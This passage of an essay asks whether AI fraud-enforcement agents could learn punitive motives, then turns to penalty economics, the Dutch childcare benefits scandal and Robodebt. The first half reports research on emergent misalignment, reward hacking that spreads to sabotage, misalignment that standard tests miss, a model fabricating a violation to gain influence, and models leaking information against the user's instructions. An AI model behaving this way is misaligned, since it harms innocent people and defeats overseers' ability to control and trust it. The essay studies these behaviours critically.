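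### A model trained towards the worst rating

A model can pursue the worst available outcome without any misfired goal if a programmer reverses a sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue text in ways that human raters liked when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. The model was then rewarded for writing what the raters would like least. This would normally have led to gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the term that discouraged the model from straying too far from natural language, so the model kept writing fluently.

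The raters were told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to halt the process, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota production line.

The model had learned the behavior it was rewarded for, so the episode is weak evidence about hidden goals. But it shows how much one wrong sign can change what a model learns. If a right block earns 1 point, a missed fraud loses 1, and a programmer enters the penalty for a wrong block as +1 instead of −1, the agent earns a point for every block and does best by blocking everyone. Somebody would probably notice that within hours. The same mistake could be harder to spot with a very small penalty, such as the 0.006 in eBay's few-shot reward,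 because it would hardly change how the agent ranked payments, and the engineers set the threshold afterwards.

### Narrow training that spreads

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The examples didn't label the code as insecure. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then gave malicious answers to 20 percent of a selection of unrelated questions and 5.9 percent of a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. When a user complained about her husband, the fine-tuned model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, "misalignment" being behaviour that conflicts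 with what people want from the model. Other researchers got malicious answers 40 percent of the time after fine-tuning models on bad medical or financial advice.

So a model trained to do one kind of harm may start to favour harm in general. If training a model to freeze accounts wrongly had the same effect, it could produce the third agent in the table. But the two kinds of training differ in whether the model can recognise the harm. A model that knows about programming can recognise insecure code as bad work, and the fine-tuned GPT-4o rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. An agent that learns to block payments sees a suspicious file and takes the normal action for such files, and nothing in the file shows that the customer is honest. Training would be closer to Betley's if an insurer taught a model to deny claims it could see were valid, or to make up grounds for denying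 them.

The effect also varies widely between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, excluding questions on the training topic. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. The two newest models changed least, although the fine-tuning method may have reached too little of Qwen's network to have much effect.

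Domingues and colleagues' results also show how easily a test can miss a change. Across the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions that researchers usually ask, but it raised discrimination by 0.18. They didn't test for a preference for punishing people, so a model could have acquired one without its score changing.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly restores a misaligned model, but this effect largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. A comparison between two enforcement agents would therefore need training sets that match in style and length as well as in subject.

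Something similar happens in reward models, which score other models' answers and supply the reward for training them. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. One of the models had never preferred the harmful answer before this training. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 86 to 97 percent of pairs from seven other fields, including law and home safety. A control model, trained to prefer the politer of two sound answers, chose the harmful one in about 10 percent of test pairs. On answers to eight general, open-ended questions, the two versions trained to prefer harmful answers chose them in only 17 and 37 percent of pairs.

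An enforcement agent trained on scores from such a model could earn reward for harm in cases nobody had labelled. However, Puri and Prakash marked the harmful answer as better every time. A reward that only undercounts wrong flags gives a much weaker push, and most published fraud rewards subtract something for them.

If a model did come to value penalties themselves, engineers might find it hard to stop that from spreading to other subjects. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that when fine-tuning updates a whole model, the trained behaviour and its spread to other subjects increase together, and that the relationship between them is much the same across different models and settings. Adjusting the usual settings generally couldn't reduce the spread without also weakening the trained behaviour.

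Standard safety tests might not reveal the problem either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4 percent of answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted as Python code, the rate was 22 percent for a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and 25 percent for one trained on 90 percent. In another experiment, they trained a model on recipes, one-fifth of which were for poisonous fish dishes. It answered a question about boredom on a road trip harmlessly every time, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was for fishing.

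Similarly, an enforcement agent could seem harmless in conversation but become punitive when its prompt contains account numbers and risk scores. To detect this, testers would need to use case files that resemble its training data.

### Learning to cheat on a reward

Few enforcers would deliberately train a model on harmful examples. They are more likely to use a reward that favors the wrong behavior. A model is reward hacking when it exploits such a reward without doing the intended task. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect on a smaller scale in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would tend to fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. The model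 became clearly more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others.

In one of their tests, the model plays a trading assistant and learns from emails that the firm will expand its AI trading programme if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking securities rules. The model can fabricate the violation. A model that does this harms an innocent person to gain influence, and it would have nothing to gain from the accusation if the board stopped counting violations. Such a model is dangerous, but not spiteful by Macé's definition.

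Whether a learned behaviour leads to wider misbehaviour seems to depend on how the training presents it. When the training prompt said "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model still learned to cheat, but it otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to. By analogy, an agent rewarded for blocks under a prompt that describes blocking as ordinary fraud prevention may become little more willing to harm people in general.

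Two studies give reasons not to rely on this. Dubiński and colleagues found that such prompts can leave misalignment that reappears when a later prompt has a similar form, even if it means the opposite. Jose and Stastny tried to convey the same message in advance by training the model on some 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model endorsed the message when asked, but after it learned to cheat, its average misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents.

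OpenAI's results were milder. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active, which they regard as a possible early warning. Some of the difference may be because GPT-4o was trained on examples of cheating, while Llama was rewarded for cheating it came upon through trial and error.

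### Language models that punish

Economists study punishment with games in which punishing costs the punisher money. *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025) had language models judge 60 proposals for splitting $30 between two players. The model could accept a split, or give up part of its own $10 to wipe out the proposer's earnings. The other player got the same amount either way. Each round had a new pair of players, so punishment couldn't make a proposer treat anyone better later in the game. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3 still punished at high rates. *Outraged AI* (2025), which used nearly the same game with points instead of dollars, concluded that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness.

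Imitation is a simpler explanation than vengefulness for why the models paid to hurt unfair players, although paying to punish someone with no benefit to the victim looks a lot like vengefulness. People also punish in this game, and the models have probably read about the experiments. The money is only a number in a prompt, so giving it up is no sacrifice. The models also couldn't compensate the victim, so punishment was their only way to act on an objection to the split.

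*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes another game, in which players choose how many tokens to contribute and can then punish one another. The option to punish raises human players' contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but it lowered the language models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, because the models tended to punish the players who contributed most. That pattern doesn't fit deterrence, and it doesn't fit vengeance either, since the punishment a model received in one round was barely correlated with the punishment it gave in the next (between −0.13 and +0.12). Differences in how the sanction was worded didn't explain it, and the models seem to have punished whoever stood out.

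That explanation is less sinister than spite, but it's not much comfort to the person who stands out. The agents in *Argo-Bench* that froze between 50 and 71 innocent restaurants also acted on a suspicious pattern without checking for an innocent cause. Other agents in the same benchmark let most of the guilty go, which would be unlikely if a model valued bans for their own sake.

### Language models that report wrongdoing

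Models also act against suspected wrongdoers when nobody has asked them to. Anthropic studied this in 2025 with Petri, a tool in which one AI system tests another in simulated situations. It gave models routine office work in fictional organisations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to disclose it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores for this behaviour ranged from about 0.25 for GPT-5 to about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.1. Scores were at or near their lowest when the instructions didn't give the model freedom to act on its own, and they also fell when the organisation's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing.

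Some models tried to report conduct that the files explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than consistently aiming to reduce harm. These reports would be an odd kind of wrong flag, because the same files contained the evidence that cleared the accused.

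*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case that is easier to sympathise with. GPT-5.5 works on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that he wants to hide from investors. In some runs the model helps him. In another, it passes details to the lawyer handling the closure and, although Marcus has told it to stop, warns investors not to rely on the figures he sent them. OpenAI's rules for its models forbid "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality" and call for a refusal instead.

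The model overstepped its authority, but its warning was for the likely victims. It seems to have been trying to prevent harm, and there is no sign that it acted in order to hurt Marcus. Models also rarely went outside the organisation in a separate scenario, in which an AI company misreports a safety result. Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. The models themselves sent confidential information to outsiders in 9 of the 260 runs, and no model did so more than three times.

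The same study found that models used as judges sometimes change their verdicts because of the consequences. An enforcement model with information about the penalty could therefore flag too few people as well as too many.

### A test that would separate the motives

None of these experiments lets a model choose between a penalty and a harmless remedy that works equally well. Such a choice would distinguish between the agents in the opening table, and researchers could set it up with existing tools.

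Researchers would train several copies of one language model on the same simulated bank accounts, some fraudulent and some honest. During training, the only actions would be to freeze an account or leave it alone. Half the copies would earn a point for every freeze, and the other half would earn a point for every correct decision. An untrained copy would show the model's original preferences. The copies rewarded for freezes would probably learn to freeze nearly everyone, so the comparison should use only fraudulent accounts that both groups freeze when the only other option is to leave the account alone.

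The researchers would then add a third action, holding the payment until the customer confirms it by text message. They would state in the instructions that this stops fraud exactly as often as a freeze, costs the bank the same, and does the customer no harm. The choice is realistic because anti-abuse systems already use actions that range from a mild annoyance to total loss of an account, as *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) notes.

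A model that values only correct decisions has no reason to prefer either action, so it might still freeze half the accounts. The relevant evidence is therefore the difference in freezing rates between the two groups. With 400 cases, the researchers could measure each copy's rate to within about 5 percentage points. They would also need several training runs, since the same training can produce different results each time. If they trained five copies on each reward and the reward had no effect, all five copies rewarded for freezes would have higher freezing rates than the other five only once in 252 tries.

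A gap could still have mundane causes. Copies that have frozen thousands of accounts may do it again out of habit, much as Martin and Roger's classifier kept answering a question that no longer applied. The researchers could check for habit by changing the setting and the names of the actions. For example, the model might run a school's exams and choose between suspending pupils who copy answers and seating everyone so that copying is impossible. The researchers could also make the penalty less effective than the remedy. If a copy still chose a freeze when freezes stopped 10 percent fewer frauds than the remedy, it would be giving up prevention in order to penalise.

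A model may also impose penalties because it expects them to earn points, as they did in training. Researchers could test for this by telling the model that only remedies now earn points. A model that switches to remedies was pursuing the points, while one that keeps freezing accounts has a stronger attachment to the penalty.

Even that wouldn't be evidence of spite. To test for spite, the researchers would offer the model freezes of one day and thirty days with the same preventive effect, and see whether it picked the longer one. They could test for vengefulness by asking the model whether to penalize people who can't offend again, when the penalty would deter nobody. A vengeful model would choose the penalty for the guilty but not for the innocent.

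The closest precedent shows why one setting isn't enough. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to hear bad advice. A model could earn high ratings from these users by encouraging them or by giving safe advice in a way they liked. Larger models exploited users less when playing a therapist (the correlation between size and harmful exploitation was −0.84), but more when acting as a general assistant that people asked about risky plans (+0.81). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features of the settings, such as the model's role and how openly the prompt signalled that a user was easy to exploit.

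A model might therefore choose the harmless remedy at a bank and the penalty in a benefits office. The training method matters too. These models learned only from their own answers, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that this gave some protection, since a model can't be rewarded for harm that it never tries. An enforcement agent trained on a file of other people's penalties wouldn't have that protection, so the researchers should test both methods.

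## How heavy the penalty is, and who bears its cost

In Britain and Michigan, lawmakers and officials, rather than the fraud-screening software, set the consequences of being flagged. An honest claimant might wait an extra day for her money in Britain but owe several times the disputed benefit in Michigan. Lawmakers and officials can change these consequences without changing the software.

When the penalty changes, the threshold should change too. In the earlier example, wrongly stopping a claim did £2,000 of harm, and the agency did best to flag only claims with more than a 73 percent probability of fraud. If the agency only delayed the payment for a short check, and the harm fell to £200, the threshold would drop to 25 percent. If it also reclaimed past payments and took part of the claimant's wages, and the harm rose to £20,000, the threshold would be 96 percent. So if lawmakers raise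 the penalty and nobody adjusts the threshold, the agency will flag too many people even though its model is as accurate as before.

### Why severe penalties look cheap

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gives the classic economic argument about the size of penalties. It assumes that people break a rule when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time in other ways. If *p* is the probability of conviction and *f* is the penalty, the expected penalty is *p* × *f*. An offender who cares only about the average result sees no difference between a one in two chance of losing £200 and a one in a hundred chance of losing £10,000.

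The enforcer does see a difference, because catching half of all offenders takes far more staff than catching one in a hundred. It can save money by cutting *p* and raising *f* in proportion, and offenders will break the rule just as often. Becker concludes that, for such offenders, society loses least when *p* is close to zero and *f* is very high. The argument is even stronger if offenders dislike risk.

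He writes the loss to society as

*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*,

where *O* is the number of offences, *D* is the harm they do minus what offenders gain, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of the punishments. Here *b* is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and more than one for prison, which costs the public money as well as hurting the prisoner. Benefit agencies mostly impose debts and fines, so in this formula severity costs them almost nothing.

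The formula has no term for people who are punished by mistake. The number of punishments is *p* × *O*, a share of the offences, so in the formula everyone punished has committed an offence.

Becker did not think that real enforcers should make penalties as high as possible. People with experience of the courts generally believed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction (*p*) than to the size of the punishment (*f*). In his model, this means that offenders like risk and that the best policy sets both *p* and *f* at moderate values. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high. Automation can remove that obstacle, as MiDAS did by bypassing Michigan's reluctant fraud staff.

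Another of Becker's results suggests that automated enforcers should be lenient. Better technology makes it cheaper to catch offenders, so an enforcer has less need for severe punishments. Becker suggests that this may be why punishments became milder as policing improved. By the same reasoning, an agency that can screen every claim in seconds has less reason to ruin the few people it catches, but Michigan still imposed heavy penalties when it automated its accusations.

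### What severity does to people who broke no rule

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, by Raman Ebrahimi and Massimo Franceschetti, adds the wrongly accused to this argument. In their model, a lender scores applicants on details that some of them can fake, and audits each detail with probability *p*. An applicant whom the lender catches is worse off by Δ than if it had accepted her, counting both the lost loan and any penalty on top. If faking saves her *D* compared with qualifying honestly, or with not qualifying at all when that would be better, she is deterred when

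*p* × Δ ≥ *D*.

In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or overstate her assets at a cost of 0.2, so faking saves her 0.4. The penalty for getting caught is 2. If the lender audits 5 percent of asset figures, her expected loss is 0.1 and she fakes. If it audits 40 percent, her expected loss is 0.8 and she earns the credential. Any audit rate of 20 percent or more would have stopped her from faking.

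Audits also flag some honest people. Once audits have made faking unprofitable, further audits deter nobody and only add wrong flags. If the lender audits enough applicants, honest people stop applying. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 16 percent of the honest people it checks, and the difference in value to an applicant between being accepted and being caught is ten times the value of being accepted. Honest people are then better off not applying if the lender audits more than 62.5 percent of them.

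Enforcement policies that deter equally well can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose 5 percent of audits of honest people end in a wrong flag, and the harm of a wrong flag grows with the square of the penalty, so doubling the penalty quadruples the harm.

| | Frequent and mild | Rare and severe |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Severity | 2 | 10 |
| Deterrence (detection × severity) | 1 | 1 |
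| Honest people wrongly flagged | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Harm per wrong flag | 4 | 100 |
| Expected harm per honest person | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The severe policy produces a fifth as many wrong flags but does five times as much harm. A manager who tracked only the number of wrong flags would think switching to it had cut the problem by 80 percent.

The firm in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model makes exactly this mistake. It loses accuracy with every wrong flag, so it does want fewer of them, but it doesn't bear the harm that each one does. It therefore chooses the highest penalty the law allows and as little detection as will still deter cheating. A social planner, who subtracts the harm, chooses a severity of

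Δ* = √(2(*qα* + *c*) / (*κqα*)),

where *q* is the share of honest applicants, *α* is the share of audits of honest people that wrongly flag them, *c* is the cost of auditing and *κ* is the weight on harm. (Their harm function is half the square of the penalty.) With the values from one of their simulations, where *q* is 0.5, *α* is 0.16, *c* is 0.12 and *κ* is 0.22, the formula gives a severity of about 4.8. The firm would go to that simulation's limit of 8, and the planner would audit about 1.7 times as often as the firm. The gain from cheating does not appear in the formula, so when cheating becomes more tempting, the planner should check more people and leave the penalty alone.

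All this depends on harm growing faster than the penalty. If harm were proportional to the penalty, both policies in the table would do the same expected harm of 0.05, and the severe one would be cheaper to run. If most of the harm came from the accusation itself, as when an employer turns someone down over even a minor fraud finding, honest people would be better off with fewer and heavier penalties. The assumption is more convincing for debts, because a family may be able to pay the first €500 from savings but may lose their car or home paying the last €5,000.

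### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, tax officials turned small errors into debts of that size. Since 2005, the Dutch Tax and Customs Administration has paid working parents an allowance towards childcare in advance, and the parents pay the rest of the bill. The agency could reclaim the money if a later check found a problem, and in the early years the check sometimes came five years after the payment.

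*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, traced the harshness to the design of the law. In 2004, the advisers who review Dutch bills recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because it thought such a large operation had to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

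Officials then adopted an "all or nothing" rule. They reclaimed the whole year's allowance if a parent had left out a signature or failed to pay part of her own share of the bill, although she had already spent the money on childcare. The law did not require this. In 2009, the government's lawyer advised that officials could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits, but also called the strict reading "arguable". The administration chose the strict reading and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, let it stand until October 2019, and officials came to believe that only a change in the law could soften it. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a later inquiry criticised the court for continuing to approve the rule after its disastrous effects were known. The court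 apologised to parents in 2021.

A second decision made the debts much harder to pay. Parents could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. After two years they no longer had to make payments, though officials could withhold other benefits and tax rebates for three more years. But officials refused such a plan if they thought the debt probably came from intent or gross negligence. These parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments and could be refused debt counselling. If they fell behind, officials could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes.

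Suppose a mother received €12,000 in allowance for a year and failed to pay €400 of her own share. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she owed the full €12,000. She would have owed €400 if officials had reclaimed only the unpaid share, as the tax administration itself proposed in 2014. If she could afford €50 a month, the normal plan would have taken €1,200 over two years, but with the label she had to pay €500 a month. The poorest families tended to face the largest debts because the allowance was highest for parents on low incomes. The chair of the later inquiry spoke of letters demanding €125,000 at short notice, according to the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

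Full repayment could not deter parents who didn't know they were breaking a rule. In 2013, officials at the social affairs ministry warned that it was a very severe penalty when childcare organisations had advertised "free childcare" and parents had no idea this was forbidden.

### Whole groups under suspicion

Public anger about fraud peaked in 2013, after the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The tax administration set up a team to pursue the organisers of large frauds. When the team suspected a childcare organisation, officials often stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it before investigating any of them.

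Senior officials called this an "80/20" approach, in which 80 percent of the parents were in the wrong and 20 percent were not. The 2020 inquiry found no figures to support that ratio. Even if it had been accurate, it would not have justified the penalty, because an 80 percent probability of guilt is above the 73 percent threshold for a £2,000 harm but well below the 96 percent threshold for a £20,000 one. In CAF 11, the case that first drew the National Ombudsman's attention, investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation.

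The social affairs ministry also planned to use parents' allowances to force badly run childminding centres to close. It would stop the allowances of parents whose paperwork contained errors, which would cut off the centres' income. The parents would lose the money first, although the ministry meant to punish the centres. According to the project proposal, most centres had inaccurate contracts or timesheets.

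### What the risk model did

The tax administration also used a self-learning risk model to select suspicious applications for staff to check by hand. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators. The Dutch data protection authority found that it discriminated, because one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model influenced which families officials examined, but people made the decisions that left some of them with ruinous debts.

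| Decision | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which applications to check by hand | The risk model |
| Stopping payments to all clients of a suspected organisation | Tax officials |
| Reclaiming a whole year's allowance for one error | Tax officials, with the court's approval |
| Refusing an affordable repayment plan | Tax officials |
| Leaving out a hardship clause | The cabinet and parliament |

Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister responsible, told parliament in 2013 that the extra checks might make law-abiding people wait longer for their money. If a delay had been the only consequence, the model would still have discriminated but done far less damage. A fairer model would instead have spread the same ruinous debts more evenly.

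Better precision would not have solved the problem either. If a missing signature was enough to lose the allowance, the model's flag on a file without one was correct under the rule, even if the parent was honest and had paid for every hour of childcare.

The second inquiry, published by the House of Representatives as *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and justice", 2024), blamed all three branches of government. Its members concluded that flawed laws had erased the difference between fraud and mistakes, that the government had increased fines for both, and that agencies had made matters worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores. They warned that the underlying patterns remained.

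### The number of victims, and redress in 2026

Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied the label of intent or gross negligence to 25,000 to 35,000 people. When the government checked a random sample, it found that 94 percent of the labels were unjustified by present-day standards, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parents why. As in Michigan, this shows that officials lacked adequate grounds, not that 94 percent of the people labeled were honest. A 2016 memo proposed automatically applying the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000, to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. The inquiry could not establish whether officials acted on it.

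The all-or-nothing rule ended in late 2019, after the Council of State reversed its position. More than 69,000 people later applied for redress, and officials had assessed their applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Basic compensation paid so far totals just over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 per victim, according to government answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate. That implies roughly 42,000 recognised victims.

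Many of them are still waiting for compensation for further losses. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament, junior minister Sandra Palmen reports more than 20,000 such claims and expects about 26,000. The committee that handled most of them would have needed another ten to twenty years, so the government is moving parents to faster procedures and aims to finish by the end of 2027. One of these procedures had produced about 75 signed settlements in its first six months. In 2017, as a lawyer in the benefits department, Palmen had warned her managers that it had acted wrongly.

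The state itself owes parents penalty payments when it misses a deadline for deciding their claims. In June 2026, the Council of State concluded that these payments no longer worked as an incentive. The government lacked the capacity to decide the claims in time, so the penalties could not make it faster.

The number of victims is also in dispute. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Part of the dispute is about parents who lost their allowance because they had supposedly not answered a letter. Officials counted some of them as victims when the tax administration couldn't show that it had written to them. Palmen rejects NRC's account because the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. She also refuses to reopen the assessments, partly to spare parents more uncertainty.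 Michigan's unanswered questionnaires support her point about the records, but the figure of 42,000 is not a reliable count of people who had made no mistake.

### Whether harm to the guilty is a cost

Some of the Dutch parents had broken a rule, and a few had committed fraud. Whether their losses also count as a cost depends on what punishment is for.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that they do. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he wrote that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that it is acceptable only if it prevents a greater evil. He counted an offender's pain as much as anyone else's. He rejected punishment when there was no harm to prevent, when it can't deter, when it does more harm than it prevents, or when something milder would work as well. A penalty can't deter a parent who believed the advertisements for free childcare,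 for example.

Bentham could still favour harsh penalties, on the rule that "the more deficient in certainty a punishment is, the severer it should be". Becker quotes this rule and replies that it holds only if the chance of conviction is fixed. When an enforcer can choose both the chance of conviction and the severity of the penalty, the best values often rise and fall together, so the rule is not a general argument for rare and severe penalties.

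On the retributive view, wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to what they did, and this deserved suffering is good in itself. Immanuel Kant, the view's best-known defender, imagined an island people about to disband and leave. He argued that they should first execute the last murderer in their prison, although nobody would remain to be deterred. A fraudster's deserved loss is therefore not a cost on this view, but any further loss is an injustice, and so is any punishment of the innocent.

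Economists have a narrower dispute about whose gains and losses belong in a cost-benefit analysis. Becker includes offenders' gains from the offence and their losses from punishment. George Stigler, another Chicago economist, objected in 1970 that society has already condemned the gains from crime, so there is no reason to count them. The question matters a good deal for benefit fraud. If the fraudster's losses count in full, stopping an £800 fraud saves the agency £800 and costs the fraudster £800, which leaves a net loss of the £50 the agency spent on the review. One answer is that stopping fraud deters others from putting effort into it. Becker argues that when many people compete to steal, the time and equipment they use up are worth about as much as what they take, so the amount stolen is a fair first estimate of the waste.

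These disagreements affect the threshold less than one might expect. In the example from the start of this section, a review costs the agency £50, a fraud costs it £800, and wrongly stopping a claimant does them £2,000 of harm. Suppose the penalty also does £300 of harm to each fraudster, beyond the loss of the £800. The agency could count that £300 as a cost, ignore it, or count it as a benefit, which is a crude version of the retributive view.

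| Harm to the guilty | Threshold if harm to the innocent counts | Threshold if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a cost | 82% | 10% |
| Ignored | 73% | 6% |
| Counts as a benefit | 66% | 5% |

The agency's view about the guilty moves the threshold less than ten percentage points from 73 percent. Leaving out harm to the innocent lowers it to 10 percent or less, whichever view the agency takes.

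None of the three views supports leaving out harm to innocent people who are flagged. Critics of Bentham argue that he would have to accept punishing an innocent person if it deterred enough crime, but even then the person's suffering would count as a cost that the benefits had to outweigh. Some people give no weight to offenders' losses because they think offenders have forfeited their claim, but that reason doesn't apply to people who did nothing wrong. Many retributivists would object to treating the punishment of an innocent person as merely a cost. They think it is wrong whatever the benefits, so they would want a higher threshold than any in the table.

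An agency also doesn't know for certain who is guilty, so it can only leave out the harm to people it has labelled guilty. A Dutch official who left out the harm to everyone labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence would have ignored the losses of at least 25,000 people. Judging by the sample, the government had adequate grounds for the label in only about one case in seventeen.

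## Savings targets and fees that pay for denial

An agency can count harm to innocent people as a gain just by recording the money it withholds as a saving. This can happen without machine learning. In Australia, the software did little more than divide a year's wages by 26.

### A saving on the day of the letter

The agency stopped Tom's payments of £500 a month and demanded back £1,000. If its accountants assume that a false claim would have run for another year, they record a saving of £7,000 on the day the letter goes out, with £6,000 from future payments and £1,000 from the debt. That figure relies on guesses that Tom's claim was false and that it would have continued. Four months later Tom wins his appeal, and the agency pays him £2,000 in arrears and cancels the debt. It has saved nothing, but the £7,000 stays in its total savings unless somebody removes it.

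The agency could wait until the appeal deadline has passed before it books any savings. That would deal with Tom's case, but the savings would still include cases where the claimant was innocent and didn't appeal, because the accounts don't distinguish these claimants from fraudsters who had no defence.

A savings target adds pressure to find more cases. Suppose a government has promised £10 million in savings from an agency whose staff can find only £7 million in wrong payments. A careful manager who reports the £3 million shortfall appears to be doing a worse job than one who makes up the difference with doubtful cases. Ministers may also have already planned to spend the £10 million, so an official who questions the method is also questioning whether the government can fund those plans.

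### Robodebt and a casual worker's year

The Australian government's 2015 budget projected A$1.5 billion from a new scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which became known as Robodebt. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the financial regulator APRA, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on "income averaging".

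Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the department used annual tax records. Its software spread the year's earnings evenly across fortnights, as MiDAS did with quarterly wages across weeks, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Leah, a hypothetical casual worker, is employed by a fruit-packing shed all year but gets shifts for only half of it. She earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13, when she claims benefits. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100.

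| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | not checked | A$100 |

The software concludes that Leah received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,850. In fact she owes nothing.

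Averaging would have given the right answer for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It fails for Leah because a benefit can't fall below zero. Under this rule it reaches zero at A$1,200 a fortnight, so anything she earned above that would not have reduced her benefit further. Averaging moves some of those earnings into fortnights where they do reduce it. The method can also err in the claimant's favour, since someone who earned nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next would appear to be owed A$50. But the large errors are against people who move in and out of full-time work.

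Before Robodebt, a mismatch with the tax records was only a reason to look at a case. The older system found about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of those with the highest risk because checking the rest by hand cost too much. Robodebt made claimants explain the difference themselves, and if they didn't enter their own figures, the software used the average. Leah would have had to find payslips from years earlier, and some debts went back further than the tax office asks people to keep records.

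The department could now send about 20,000 notices a week, as many cases as its staff had previously investigated in a year. It had a reasonable argument for more checks, since staff had been leaving some 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined and some of those people had probably been overpaid. But the cost of staff time had also given officials a reason to drop weak cases, which protected people like Leah.

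### The warnings, and the results that looked good

Officials had doubts about the law before the budget. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need for legislative change with Human Services throughout January and February 2015. On 20 February Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a minute that mentioned this possible need and agreed to have a proposal developed. The version that went to Cabinet did not disclose that the department intended to use income averaging.

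In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found the proposal misleading. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that there had been remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal and little thought about how it would affect welfare recipients. She described public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings". The inquiry referred several people, including Morrison, for further investigation. Australia's anti-corruption commission examined specific events from 2015, 2017 and 2018 and concluded that Morrison had relied on his department's advice (NACC, 2026).

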